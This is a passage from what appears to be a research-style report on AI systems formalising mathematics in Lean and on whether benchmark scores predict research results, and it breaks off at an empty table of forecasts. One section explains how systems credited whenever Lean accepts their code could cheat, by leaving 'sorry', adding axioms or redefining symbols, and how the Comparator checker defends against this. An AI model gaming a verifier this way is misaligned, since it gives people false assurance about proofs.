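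Even if the statement is right, the Lean proof may differ from the written one. Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a written proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to translate the proof into Lean. They had deliberately factorised the polynomial incorrectly as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. Astra found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid Lean proof. Anyone who took the valid Lean proof as a check on the written one would have accepted a false argument.

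### How Comparator guards against cheating

Systems that get credit whenever Lean accepts their code may find ways to cheat. The crudest ways are to leave the placeholder "sorry" where the proof should be, or to add the desired result as a new axiom. A subtler way is to change what the statement means. Lean lets users define what a symbol such as + or < means for a particular kind of object, so a submission can redefine one of these symbols and make the statement easier to prove without changing how it looks.

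Comparator, the separate checker in FrontierMath Erdős, is designed to catch such tricks. It was built by Lean FRO, which develops Lean. The problem setter supplies a trusted file with the statement but no proof, and the solver supplies a file with the proof. Comparator compares the statements in the two files and the definitions behind them, so redefining a symbol doesn't work. It also limits the axioms a proof can use. This rules out both "sorry", which Lean records as an extra axiom, and a shortcut that relies on the output of a compiled program.

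Comparator can't check whether the trusted statement expresses the intended mathematics. The best protection is to use a statement that other people wrote and reviewed before anyone had a proof, because nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof. For Navier–Stokes, OpenAI used the version in *Formal Conjectures* with only technical changes, such as changes to notation. That collection also contained a statement of the Jacobian conjecture before anyone announced the counterexample.

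Statements written alongside a proof need more care. One family of results in OpenAI's October release is titled "Joint metric and connection recovery from one boundary patch", but *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) notes in its reference list that OpenAI's Lean code for this family is instead about the nonuniqueness of scalar conductivity. A reader who saw only that the family came with Lean code could easily assume that Lean had checked the result in the title.

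Outsiders can reduce this risk by formalising results themselves. The same list includes an independent Lean version of another of the October families and two separate Lean projects on a weaker form of OpenAI's partial Riemann result, with 11/12 in place of 7/8.

### Formal benchmarks and their scores

In most formal benchmarks, the model gets a statement in Lean and has to prove it. miniF2F, a 2022 set of high-school-level problems, was one of the first. *Formal Conjectures* reports that the best systems now routinely solve more than 99% of it, with open-weight models close behind.

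Progress at the International Mathematical Olympiad was similarly fast. Google reached the silver-medal standard in 2024, with AlphaProof solving Lean versions of the problems. A year later, two other systems that write formal proofs, Aristotle and Seed-Prover, reached the equivalent of gold. Newer systems, including Seed-Prover 1.5, are saturating PutnamBench, which contains problems from the Putnam competition. Solutions to all these problems eventually appear online, so contamination may have raised some scores.

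*Formal Conjectures* selects 100 statements with known answers from its collection to replace the saturated tests. The scores below show how much models improved when they could run Lean, read its error messages and try again.

| Model | Solved in one answer, without tools | Solved with Lean tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 28% | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 27% | 62% |
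| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22% | 66%, inside AlphaProof Nexus |

Gemini came last without tools but second with DeepMind's harness, so these scores depend on the set-up at least as much as on the model. More computing helped AlphaProof less, raising the share of problems it solved on its own from 43% with 1,000 search steps each to 49% with 16,000.

Only 50 of the 100 statements are research results. The other 50 are mostly simple statements that the team uses to test whether its definitions work. If Opus 5 proved all of these, it proved 18 of the research results. The true figure may be higher, but the 68% doesn't show that Opus 5 can formalise two-thirds of research mathematics.

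This test mainly measures whether models can find Lean proofs of known results. People or AI tools had already translated the statements into Lean, and the models didn't necessarily receive the written proofs. The team calls the test "auto-formalization", though that term usually means translation by AI.

### Translating statements and textbooks

*Formal Conjectures* also contains some of the best evidence about translation, because its maintainers record their mistakes. After releasing the set of 100 statements, they audited it and found 14 that didn't express the intended mathematics. Seven of these differed slightly but were at least as hard to prove as the intended versions. Four were impossible to prove as written, so no system could have scored above 96%. The other three were weaker than intended, so a model could have received credit for proving less than it should have.

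Human reviewers had approved every statement before it entered the collection, so the 14% figure, which the team describes as a lower bound, shows that even reviewed translations are often wrong. It isn't an error rate for AI translation, because early contributors wrote everything by hand, although recent ones have mostly used AI tools.

The team has fixed 291 errors across the whole collection, and at least 83% of them were mistranslations of statements that were accurate and explicit in prose. In some other cases the original statement was flawed. For example, people trying to formalise Erdős problem 978 found that it needed several more conditions to match what Erdős presumably meant.

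In a far more ambitious project, Meta announced in the spring of 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 definitions and theorems in about 500,000 lines of code. Lean accepted the code, but Lean users soon objected that much of it didn't correspond to the books. Bastounis and colleagues quote several of them. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements and couldn't find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and found that the AI had apparently proved only what was already in Mathlib.

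These online comments each address one part of the project, so they don't give an error rate for the whole. But they show that Lean accepting a translation can be weak evidence that the translation is faithful. Meta had tried to check this, but mainly by asking other AI systems.

### Long proofs and missing theory

According to Epoch AI, the Lean version of the unit distance disproof is much longer than the paper mainly because Lean's library lacked some of the theory it needed. The paper cites a deep earlier result that wasn't in the library, so the Lean version had to include a proof of it from first principles.

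Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem required even more background. The theorem states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's proof, published in 1995, was 129 pages long. Kevin Buzzard had been leading a project to formalise a proof for several years, and expected it to take several more. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had formalised a proof in 11 days.

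TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that the code for the proof is 13 million lines long, more than five times the size of Mathlib. Humans gave only occasional high-level guidance. Claude proved about 30,300 smaller theorems and used 29,500 of them. According to *Claude формализовал доказательство Великой теоремы Ферма за 11 дней* (2026), dozens of agents worked in parallel and produced about six billion tokens.

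The 11 days don't include several earlier attempts by Anthropic, which supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, leaving aside boilerplate. Mereja reports that one attempt stalled because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded with Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of which theorems depend on which. They also used Mathlib and adapted some files from Buzzard's project, so the result built on years of human work.

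Claude formalised a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Buzzard explains in Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, that it followed a 1995 account of Wiles's argument by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor, whereas his own project uses a more modern proof. He also notes that this was the last theorem to be formalised from a 20-year-old list of 100 challenges. The list is the nearest thing to a benchmark for formalising known proofs, but now that all 100 theorems are done, researchers can't use it to compare future systems.

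The length of a paper is a poor guide to the length of its Lean version.

| Result | Written proof | Lean code | Lines of code per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | 18 pages | 1.2 million lines | About 67,000 |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 129 pages | 13 million lines | About 100,000 |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | 1,147 pages | About 1 million lines | About 900 |

The Yang–Mills proof has less than 2% as many lines of Lean per page as either of the others. The AI-written manuscript is probably much more self-contained, although its Lean proof may also take a different route. So a system's success with one paper is weak evidence of how it will do with another of the same length, unless both rely on similar amounts of theory not yet formalized in Lean.

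### Navier–Stokes and the paper that didn't match

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours, and that GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, formalised it in the next 17 hours. This is good evidence that a model can formalise a proof much harder than any it could be expected to find, although OpenAI doesn't report how much computing the formalisation took.

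The written proof is 166 pages long and hard to read. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said that the paper "is not written for humans". To trust the proof, mathematicians had to rely largely on the Lean code, and it was natural to assume that the code followed the paper.

In October, Bastounis and colleagues, a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge, showed that parts of the paper don't match the code. They took individual estimates from the paper, found the closest matches in a fixed version of the code, and compared the statements and proofs by hand. They also asked Astra to look for discrepancies in the places that worried them, and it found the same mismatches in about three minutes each. According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, the team had needed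 two weeks of detailed checking to notice the problem.

One mismatch is in Lemma 8.6, which concerns an operation that reverses a kind of differentiation. The paper claims that a bound on m + 4 derivatives of the original function gives a bound on m derivatives of the result. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it requires a bound on m + 5 derivatives. Both proofs sum an infinite series. The terms in the paper's series shrink like 1/k³, which is just fast enough, while the Lean proof uses the extra derivative to make them shrink like 1/k⁴.

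The other mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure. The paper cites a published theorem for this bound. The Lean proof uses a simpler fact instead and arrives at a different bound. This can be a sensible way to save work, but it means Lean never checked the paper's version.

Neither mismatch casts doubt on the main theorem, because Lean checked a complete proof that uses its own versions of these estimates. Bastounis and colleagues do not say whether the paper's argument is correct, and Hansen told the Hindustan Times that he thinks the code represents a solution. Deutschlandfunk Nova reports that OpenAI has confirmed the mismatch, and OpenAI told the Hindustan Times that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

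That would be impressive, but it leaves one of the two proofs unchecked. OpenAI described the code as a formalisation of the paper's "results", which is fair for the main theorem. But a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in another project still has to check its proof in the paper.

Mismatches like these are predictable, because the AI writes code, runs Lean, and revises the code until Lean accepts it. The written proof is only a guide, and nothing in this loop rewards the AI for following it. If the written proof contains a mistake, the AI can succeed only by departing from it.

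One possible solution is to have AI write a new paper from the Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* reports that several groups began doing this within hours of the Yang–Mills code's release. Bastounis and colleagues object that somebody would then have to check the translation instead. That's true, but the translation would at least start from a proof known to be correct, so any errors would come from the explanation.

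Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. They argue that a text may define a number without showing that it exists, as in the example of the smallest n, and that no program can always determine whether it does. People can't resolve every such case either. The theorem doesn't show how often AI will mistranslate an ordinary paper, and neither do the two mismatches, because the team went looking for them in a single paper.

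### What formal scores predict

Scores on formal benchmarks help predict whether a system can find a short Lean proof of a given statement. They have both overstated and understated the other two abilities.

High scores on miniF2F were too optimistic a guide to how well AI could translate mathematics into Lean. The best provers could already solve almost all of miniF2F when Meta announced its formalisation of 26 textbooks, yet Meta's AI often failed to translate the statements properly. miniF2F can't measure this ability because it supplies the statements already translated. Other teams had built those provers, so the comparison doesn't show that a single system was good at proving and bad at translating.

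The scores underestimated how well AI could formalise long proofs. In early September, Epoch AI reported that Astra had solved only 3% of FrontierMath Erdős, which requires proofs in Lean. Within a week, Astra had formalised a proof of the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. It had a complete argument to work from and probably a much larger budget than on the Erdős problems, where it had to find the mathematics as well, for at most $300 each.

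Nobody seems to have measured how accurately AI formalises whole research papers. The audit of 100 statements, the complaints about Meta's textbooks and the study of the Navier–Stokes proof each cover part of the question, but none gives a success rate. Buzzard told mathematicians in London in October that AI companies were doing only one part of the job, according to the Hindustan Times.

In a proper test, experts would compare every definition, theorem and proof in a set of papers chosen in advance with its Lean version. If each paper took as long as Hansen's team spent on Navier–Stokes, 20 papers would take one team most of a year. AI reviewers could work much faster. Astra confirmed each mismatch in about three minutes, although it had been told where to look. Meta's AI reviewers had not, and they approved translations in which Lean users quickly found fatal errors.

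## Whether scores track research results, across models and over time

The most direct way to test whether benchmark scores predict research results is to compare models that have both. The table lists nine, but only GPT-6 Astra has a score in every column. The general index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks in different subjects. According to Epoch AI, the leading score on this index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

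| Model | General index | FrontierMath Tier 4 | First Proof | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 98% | 7 of 10 (October) | 2 of 68 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 88% | – | 0 of 68 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 88% | – | 0 of 68 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 162 | 83% | – | 0 of 68 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | About 75% | 5 of 10 (June, Pro version) | 0 of 68 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 73% (for Opus 5) | 3 of 10 (October, in Siege) | – |
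| Kimi K3 | – | 39% | 0 of 10 (October, in Humanize) | – |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155 | 31% (before the corrections) | At most 2 of 10 (February) | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | – | 1 of 10 (June, in Momus) | – |

Of the five models that took both tests, Astra has the highest Tier 4 score and was the only one to solve any Erdős problems. The correlation between the two sets of scores is about 0.77, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. But the other four models solved none, so the correlation would be the same if Astra had solved 20 problems instead of two. Even if the two tests were unrelated, the only solver would have had a one in five chance of also having the highest Tier 4 score.

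Easier open problems separate the other models better. In Adamczewski's trial on conjectures from the encyclopedia of integer sequences, Fable 5 settled 44% of a sample, GPT-5.6 Sol 43% and GPT-5.5 26% of the full set. GPT-5.5 had only a quarter of the budget. At the rate he measured, ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending, the full budget would have raised its score to about 32%. The three models rank in the same order as on Tier 4.

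In *Beyond Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by only six points on final-answer competitions, but by 24 on olympiad proofs and 56 on the test of false statements. In the June round of First Proof, GPT-5.5 Pro passed five problems and Princeton's Gemini harness passed one, so the tests that involved proofs were a better guide to the gap. But this compares only two models, and the Princeton run had technical faults. Abouzaid and colleagues had also screened the problems on Gemini 3.1 Pro and the ordinary GPT-5.5, but not on GPT-5.5 Pro, which wasn't available without data retention. The screening may have put Gemini at a small disadvantage, though it removed only two candidate problems.

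A model's score can be a poor guide to how well a system built on it will do. In the October round, three systems that relied mainly on Astra solved four, seven and nine problems. ProofCouncil solved nine, two more than Astra alone. For June, *ProofCouncil* (2026) counts six passes for the system and four for GPT-5.5 Pro, excluding the problem lost to server errors. OpenAI's model without a harness also solved two more problems in October than in June, so the harness made about as much difference as four months of model progress.

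That comparison is rough. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two rounds, because both the problems and the scoring changed. It also points out that the results don't isolate the effect of a harness. ProofCouncil's October version used models from three companies, including Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so some of its advantage may come from combining them.

Claude Fable 5 shows the clearest mismatch between benchmark scores and research results. It scored 88% on Tier 4 and solved none of the 68 Erdős problems, but Levent Alpöge credits it with the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Its Tier 4 score would have been a poor guide to at least one of those results. The Erdős trial limited spending to $300 and allowed no human help, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how much computing or guidance went into the counterexample.

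### Kimi K3 and the open-weight gap

Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a stronger test because two benchmarks led to different predictions about it. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models on general benchmarks. Kimi K3 came out that summer, so if it was four months behind, it should have been about as capable as the closed models of the spring, such as GPT-5.4 Pro, which OpenAI released on 5 March.

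First Proof reports that its reviewers placed the Kimi system much further behind, finding it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, which dates from 11 December 2025. The lag was therefore about six months or more, even measured from Kimi K3's release.

Kimi K3's mathematics scores had already pointed to a wider gap. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* cites Epoch AI data in which it scored about 39% on Tier 4, while the best closed models scored close to 90%. The article also reports that Kimi K3 ranked ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to take first place on a test in which people choose the web page they prefer. Someone who knew only that result would have expected it to be among the best at mathematics too.

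GPT-5.4 Pro's published score of 38% is close to Kimi K3's 39%, but this doesn't confirm the four-month lag, because the 38% comes from the old version of Tier 4, which had faulty answer keys. Kimi K3 was almost certainly tested on the corrected version, since no model came near 90% on the old one. GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 18 of the 48 private problems. If all 18 are still in the corrected set, they make up 44% of its 41 private problems, and there may be other correct answers that were marked wrong under the old key. The same calculation gives GPT-5.2 Pro 37% or more. Kimi K3 was therefore probably at about GPT-5.2 Pro's level on Tier 4 or a little below it, which is close to what the reviewers concluded.

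Earlier FrontierMath results also fit this. The AI news site Aigazine reported, based on Epoch AI's data, that Chinese open-weight models were about seven months behind on Tiers 1 to 3, and that the gap was wider on harder problems. A seven-month lag in the summer of 2026 goes back to the previous winter, when GPT-5.2 Pro was new.

So the mathematics benchmark predicted the research result better than the general benchmarks did. Epoch AI's four-month estimate could still be right, since it covers many subjects and predates Kimi K3. In a later general comparison, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Kimi K3*, Kimi K3 scores 44 and Astra scores 53, or 46 at its lowest effort setting. Kimi K3 is therefore behind on this index as well, but nobody could have predicted from these scores that one model would solve seven research problems and the other none.

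The First Proof result warrants caution for two reasons. First, a system that could solve 20% of such problems, roughly what the best public models managed in February, would score zero out of ten about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). The reviewers' judgement is stronger evidence than the count, because they read the solutions and found major errors in all of them. Second, nobody ran Kimi K3 without the Humanize harness. MerLean solved fewer problems than Astra did alone, so Humanize may also have made its model worse.

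### Lags between benchmark scores and research results

If benchmarks give early warning of research ability, high scores should come before research results. The next table shows the number of calendar months from each benchmark result to three research results that others have confirmed: Harmonic's solution to the easy version of Erdős problem 124 (November 2025), the disproof of the unit distance conjecture (May 2026) and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis (November 2026). A negative number means the research result came first.

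| Benchmark result | Date | Erdős problem 124 | Unit distance | Riemann hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | July 2025 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| 13% on Tier 4 | October 2025 | 1 | 7 | 13 |
| 31% on Tier 4 | January 2026 | −2 | 4 | 10 |
| 88% on the corrected Tier 4 | June 2026 | −7 | −1 | 5 |
| 98% on the corrected Tier 4 | September 2026 | −10 | −4 | 2 |

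The olympiad gold medals came before all three results. FrontierMath's hardest tier was a worse warning, at least for anyone who waited for a high score, because AI had already disproved a famous conjecture by the time a model first reached 88%.

These lags also depend on whether the models being compared are public or unreleased. Unreleased models won the gold medals and disproved the unit distance conjecture. Public models reached a similar level on olympiad proofs only in the spring of 2026, when GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad. The unit distance result came ten months after the gold medals but only about two months after that score.

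Models don't seem to start producing famous results at a fixed score, either. In the month of OpenAI's unit distance result, the best published Tier 4 score was 48%, on the uncorrected problems. The Jacobian counterexample came in July, a month after Fable 5 scored 88% on the corrected problems. The corrections explain part of the difference between the two scores. OpenAI's unreleased model may also have been far better than any model with a published score.

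Another sign of progress in research, besides solved problems, is how often mathematicians report using AI. Epoch AI found that 4% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged the use of AI in April 2026 and 25% did in August, with 6% crediting it with a substantial contribution. Over the same months, the best Tier 4 score rose from below 50% to nearly 90%. But mathematicians may also have become more willing to admit using AI, and they would have started using it more as they heard about the famous results. Because both figures rose steeply over the same few months, they would correlate even if benchmark scores didn't predict AI's use in research.

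The general index, by contrast, rose at its usual pace while AI went from solving a few obscure problems to settling famous ones. It increased from 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to 166 for Astra in September 2026, close to the long-run rate of 14 points a year.

### Why the correlation is hard to measure

Even a benchmark that predicts research well can show a weak correlation with research results, because both scores are partly luck. The reliability of a test is the correlation to expect between two versions of it with different problems of the same kind. Reliability limits the correlation that researchers can observe:

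observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test × reliability of criterion)

Psychologists call this effect attenuation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a benchmark has a reliability of 0.9 and a true correlation of 0.8 with research ability. Suppose also that the research test has ten problems, and that systems' true success rates on it average 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

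The reliability of the research test is the share of the variance in its scores that comes from real differences between systems. The variance of the true success rates is 0.2², or 0.04. For a system with success rate p, luck adds a variance of p(1 − p)/10, and this averages 0.021 across these systems. The reliability is therefore 0.04/(0.04 + 0.021), or about 0.66, and the expected correlation is 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.66), or 0.62. With 100 problems instead of ten, the expected correlation would be about 0.74.

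Comparing only the best systems lowers the expected correlation much further. If their true success rates have a standard deviation of five percentage points, the research test's reliability falls to about 0.09 and the expected correlation to 0.23, with everything else unchanged. Most of the systems that enter First Proof use one of the few best models, so a weak correlation among them would be little evidence against the benchmark.

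A strong correlation can also arise by chance when only a few models are compared. With five models, a correlation has to be above about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and with ten it has to be above 0.63. The 0.77 correlation between Tier 4 and FrontierMath Erdős is not significant.

Some tests are also too easy or too hard to compare models. Astra missed only one Tier 4 problem, so that tier can't measure how much better Astra's successors are. FrontierMath Erdős is too hard to separate GPT-5.5 from Fable 5, which both scored zero. First Proof separated systems well in October, when scores ranged from zero to nine out of ten. But every problem in that round was solved by at least one system, so the best systems could reach ten with a few more improvements.

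Results also vary with the set-up, even when the model is the same. Jiang and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the June problems in four reduced versions of their harness. One lacked the map of failed and promising approaches, and another had no separate reviewer. Depending on the version, the model solved six to eight problems, as judged by AI. Benchmark scores also vary with the set-up, as OpenAI's and Epoch AI's very different results for o3-mini showed.

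The biggest gap in the data is that most of the famous results came from unreleased or unnamed models, which seem to have no public benchmark scores. The exceptions are Fable 5, which produced the Jacobian counterexample, and Astra. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra solved or made "substantial progress" on old problems in fields from group theory to lattice cryptography.

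Leaving out the unnamed models probably distorts the comparison. Scientific American noted that in First Proof's first round, the companies' internal efforts did far better than their public models. A comparison of public models therefore covers the weaker ones and can't show whether the models that achieved the most also had the highest scores. OpenAI could fill much of this gap by publishing the October model's Tier 4 score.

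The only research results in these comparisons are solved problems, so even a perfect correlation would cover only part of research mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them". Nobody has scores for how well AI discovers such statements, so this ability can't be compared with benchmark results.

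### One ability behind many benchmarks

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which suggests that a single general ability may lie behind most of the scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built a statistical model on this idea, and Epoch AI's general index uses the same method. They fitted it to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Each AI model m gets one number for its capability, C, and each benchmark b gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α:

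score(m, b) = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The predicted score is 50% when a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty. The slope determines how quickly the score rises with capability, and is lower for benchmarks that mix easy and hard problems.

Under the formula, a steady rise in capability could look like a breakthrough to someone who watched only one set of hard problems. Ho and colleagues estimate that the capability of the best models rises by about 0.55 units a year. Suppose a set of research problems has a slope of 6 (an invented number) and the best model is 0.5 units below its difficulty. That model solves σ(−3), or about 5%, of the problems. A year later the best model is 0.05 units above the difficulty and solves 57%, and a year after that the best model solves 97%.

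A single number predicts most of the scores fairly well. The average R² is 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. (An R² of 1 means the formula predicts every score exactly, and 0 means it does no better than guessing the average.) But Ho and colleagues assumed a single ability for simplicity, and say the assumption isn't true. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's models did the reverse.

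Mathematics is another exception. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that Claude models generally did worse on mathematics benchmarks than their general scores implied, although the gap had shrunk to one point or less for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. In September Astra was only two points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the general index and three points behind it on the coding version. Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version, a record and four points above its general score.

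Ho and colleagues also tested whether their capability scores could predict time horizons, an outside measure from the research organisation METR. A time horizon estimates the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes people. On models held back from the fit, the capability scores had an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks. FrontierMath alone had an R² of 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and the researchers caution that such a high figure is much easier to get with so few models.

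This is evidence that benchmarks can predict performance on other tasks, but a time horizon is also a test score, and nobody has yet used this approach to predict results in research mathematics. The averages published in *Beyond Benchmarks* can't help with that either, because the paper doesn't run every model on every test and estimates the missing scores with a similar statistical method. That method assumes a common ability, so the estimates will be consistent with one.

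### Early sign or by-product

The results so far are consistent with two interpretations of a high mathematics score. It could be an early sign of research ability, because solving hard test problems takes much of the same skill as solving open problems. Or it could reflect general progress, with the best models doing well on mathematics tests and in research because they are better at almost everything.

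The timing fits the second reading well. Scores rose in nearly every subject while AI was starting to solve open problems, so a different benchmark might have predicted this just as well as FrontierMath. The same few companies also lead in most subjects and can afford long research runs, so a company's wealth could raise both its scores and its research results.

The differences between models fit the first reading better. Kimi K3 was much closer to the best models on general tests than on Tier 4, and its research result was poor. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 on the general index equals about seven weeks of progress at the usual rate, but on Tier 4 it is ten percentage points. Astra solved its two Erdős problems in every attempt, whereas none of the other models solved either. In both cases the mathematics score was a better guide to the research result than the general score. Two cases aren't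 many, but they are the best evidence available that mathematics benchmarks measure something relevant to research beyond general ability.

A by-product of general progress can still be a useful predictor as long as the two stay linked. The link would break if a developer trained a model heavily on problems like those in a benchmark, because the score would rise without the general progress that used to accompany it. But if solving such problems is a large part of research ability, the same training should also improve the model's research.

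To tell the two readings apart, researchers could give the same unpublished problems, harness and budget to pairs of models with equal general scores but different mathematics scores. First Proof could include such pairs in its next round, in January 2027. But it plans to test open-weight and closed systems separately, because the gap between them is now so large. Unless both groups get the same problems, the round won't provide another comparison like the one between Kimi K3 and Astra.

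## Forecasts of AI mathematics and how they turned out

Forecasters have to commit to a claim before the event, whereas anyone who compares benchmark scores with research results afterwards already knows which results to look for. Forecasts are therefore a fairer test of whether people could anticipate research ability. But nobody can score a forecast without a date and an exact criterion, and many statements about AI and mathematics have neither.

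Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist who helped to organise First Proof, told a worried high-school student that mathematics was "quite 'safe'". The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* reprinted the interview in March 2026, but it took place before First Proof released its first answers in February. He thought so because he hadn't seen a plausible example of a language model coming up with a genuinely new idea. His forecast is still open and may never have a clear answer, because he gave no date and no test of what counts as new. Critics could now cite the long chain of theta lifts that Claude contributed to the Riemann proof, and he could reply that a human expert had found the right setting for it.

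Claims to have expected a result are also hard to check. Andrew Blumberg, another of First Proof's organisers, called the Jacobian counterexample of July 2026 "exactly the kind of thing I would expect AI to be able to do", according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*. He reasoned that the search involves trying a great many polynomials, which is hard for people and easy for machines. He may well have expected the result, but a prediction from before July would be much better evidence.

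### The first useful results

In December 2025 two people on an online forum argued about whether AI's progress on FrontierMath was evidence of progress towards doing research mathematics. One thought it was, because mathematicians had designed the problems to resemble their own work. This commenter expected AI to saturate FrontierMath's Tier 4 in about five years. They also gave a 60% chance that AI would produce proofs important enough for credible mid-ranking journals within six or seven years, which they later revised to six to nine.

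The other commenter made no forecast and doubted that FrontierMath meant more than benchmarks on which models already scored well. As a warning, they cited computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that AI would fully automate radiologists' jobs by 2021.

AI saturated Tier 4 in nine months and produced journal-quality results even sooner, whereas the commenter had expected useful research to follow saturation by one to four years. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) judged in April that some AI results were on a par with discoveries published in professional journals. Some of those results came out of long conversations with mathematicians, which left doubt about how much AI had contributed, but the disproof of the unit distance conjecture a month later removed most of that doubt.

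Daniel Litt, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, made a more accurate forecast in an interview with Epoch AI. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* (2026) dates the interview to January 2026. Litt thought it quite likely that AI would autonomously settle many "mildly interesting" conjectures within a year. He defined these as conjectures that somebody had stated in print and really cared about, preferably after at least a few hours' thought. Nathanson's question about sets of integers fits that definition well, as do some of the OEIS conjectures that models settled in controlled trials.

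In the same interview, an Epoch AI researcher extrapolated the trend in FrontierMath scores and expected the benchmark to be saturated by about the end of the following year. Litt replied that this was "somehow not relevant" to the research task they were discussing, a search for interesting new examples in algebraic geometry. The extrapolation was right, at least for the hardest tier.

### The wager on Annals papers

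Litt has also bet on much harder research. In March 2025 he gave odds of 3 to 1 to Tamay Besiroglu, co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, that AI would not be able to write papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, the top journal in the field, by March 2030. Litt breaks even at those odds if he has a 25% chance of losing, because he would then pay out three units once for every three times he won one unit. Besiroglu (2025), in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k*, gives the terms:

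- The papers must be in number theory and as good as those the *Annals* published in 2025.
- The AI must do new research without detailed mathematical guidance.
- Each paper can use at most $100,000 of computing, with no adjustment for inflation.
- The AI must be able to do this repeatedly, although one autonomous achievement as great as proving the Riemann hypothesis would also count.
- Litt is the judge, and intends to let Besiroglu win if the situation is unclear.

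In January 2026 Litt still thought 25% was about right, or slightly low. By February he expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). In between, AI systems had done better than he expected in the first round of First Proof. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that those results inspired the essay announcing his new forecast, though he also wrote that he had been slowly revising his view for a year.

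Traders changed their minds much less. In Besiroglu's prediction market on the bet, they gave him a 63% chance in October 2025, 56% by December, and 63% again by April 2026.

OpenAI's October release seems to come close to meeting the terms. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), a blogger's summary of the release, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt, with the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis among the few exceptions. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, wrote that a human who had proved that partial result would have earned "an instant Fields Medal" (Hindustan Times, *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*).

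The budget is probably large enough too. OpenAI estimated that the text its model generated to solve the ten August problems would cost about $2,000, or $200 each, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried other major problems without success. Even if those failures raised the cost a hundredfold, each solution would have cost $20,000, a fifth of the budget.

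Litt could still reasonably wait. People helped turn the August solutions into manuscripts, and mathematicians have found some of the October papers very hard to read. The Riemann proof doesn't clearly satisfy the exception for a single great achievement, because Alpöge guided Claude. The bet has more than three years left, which leaves plenty of time for models to improve on any of these points.

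### Millennium Prize problems

Forecasts about the Millennium Prize problems are harder to score than they look, because "solved" could mean that somebody has a verified proof, that a journal has published it, or that the Clay Mathematics Institute has awarded the prize.

After the Riemann proof, thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* and *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, on Timothy B. Lee's site Understanding AI, collected earlier forecasts. The table combines these with Litt's January forecasts, a forecast from the forecasting site Metaculus (*When will a computer program be listed as an author*), and prediction market odds from Solflare (*When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?*).

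| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome by the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
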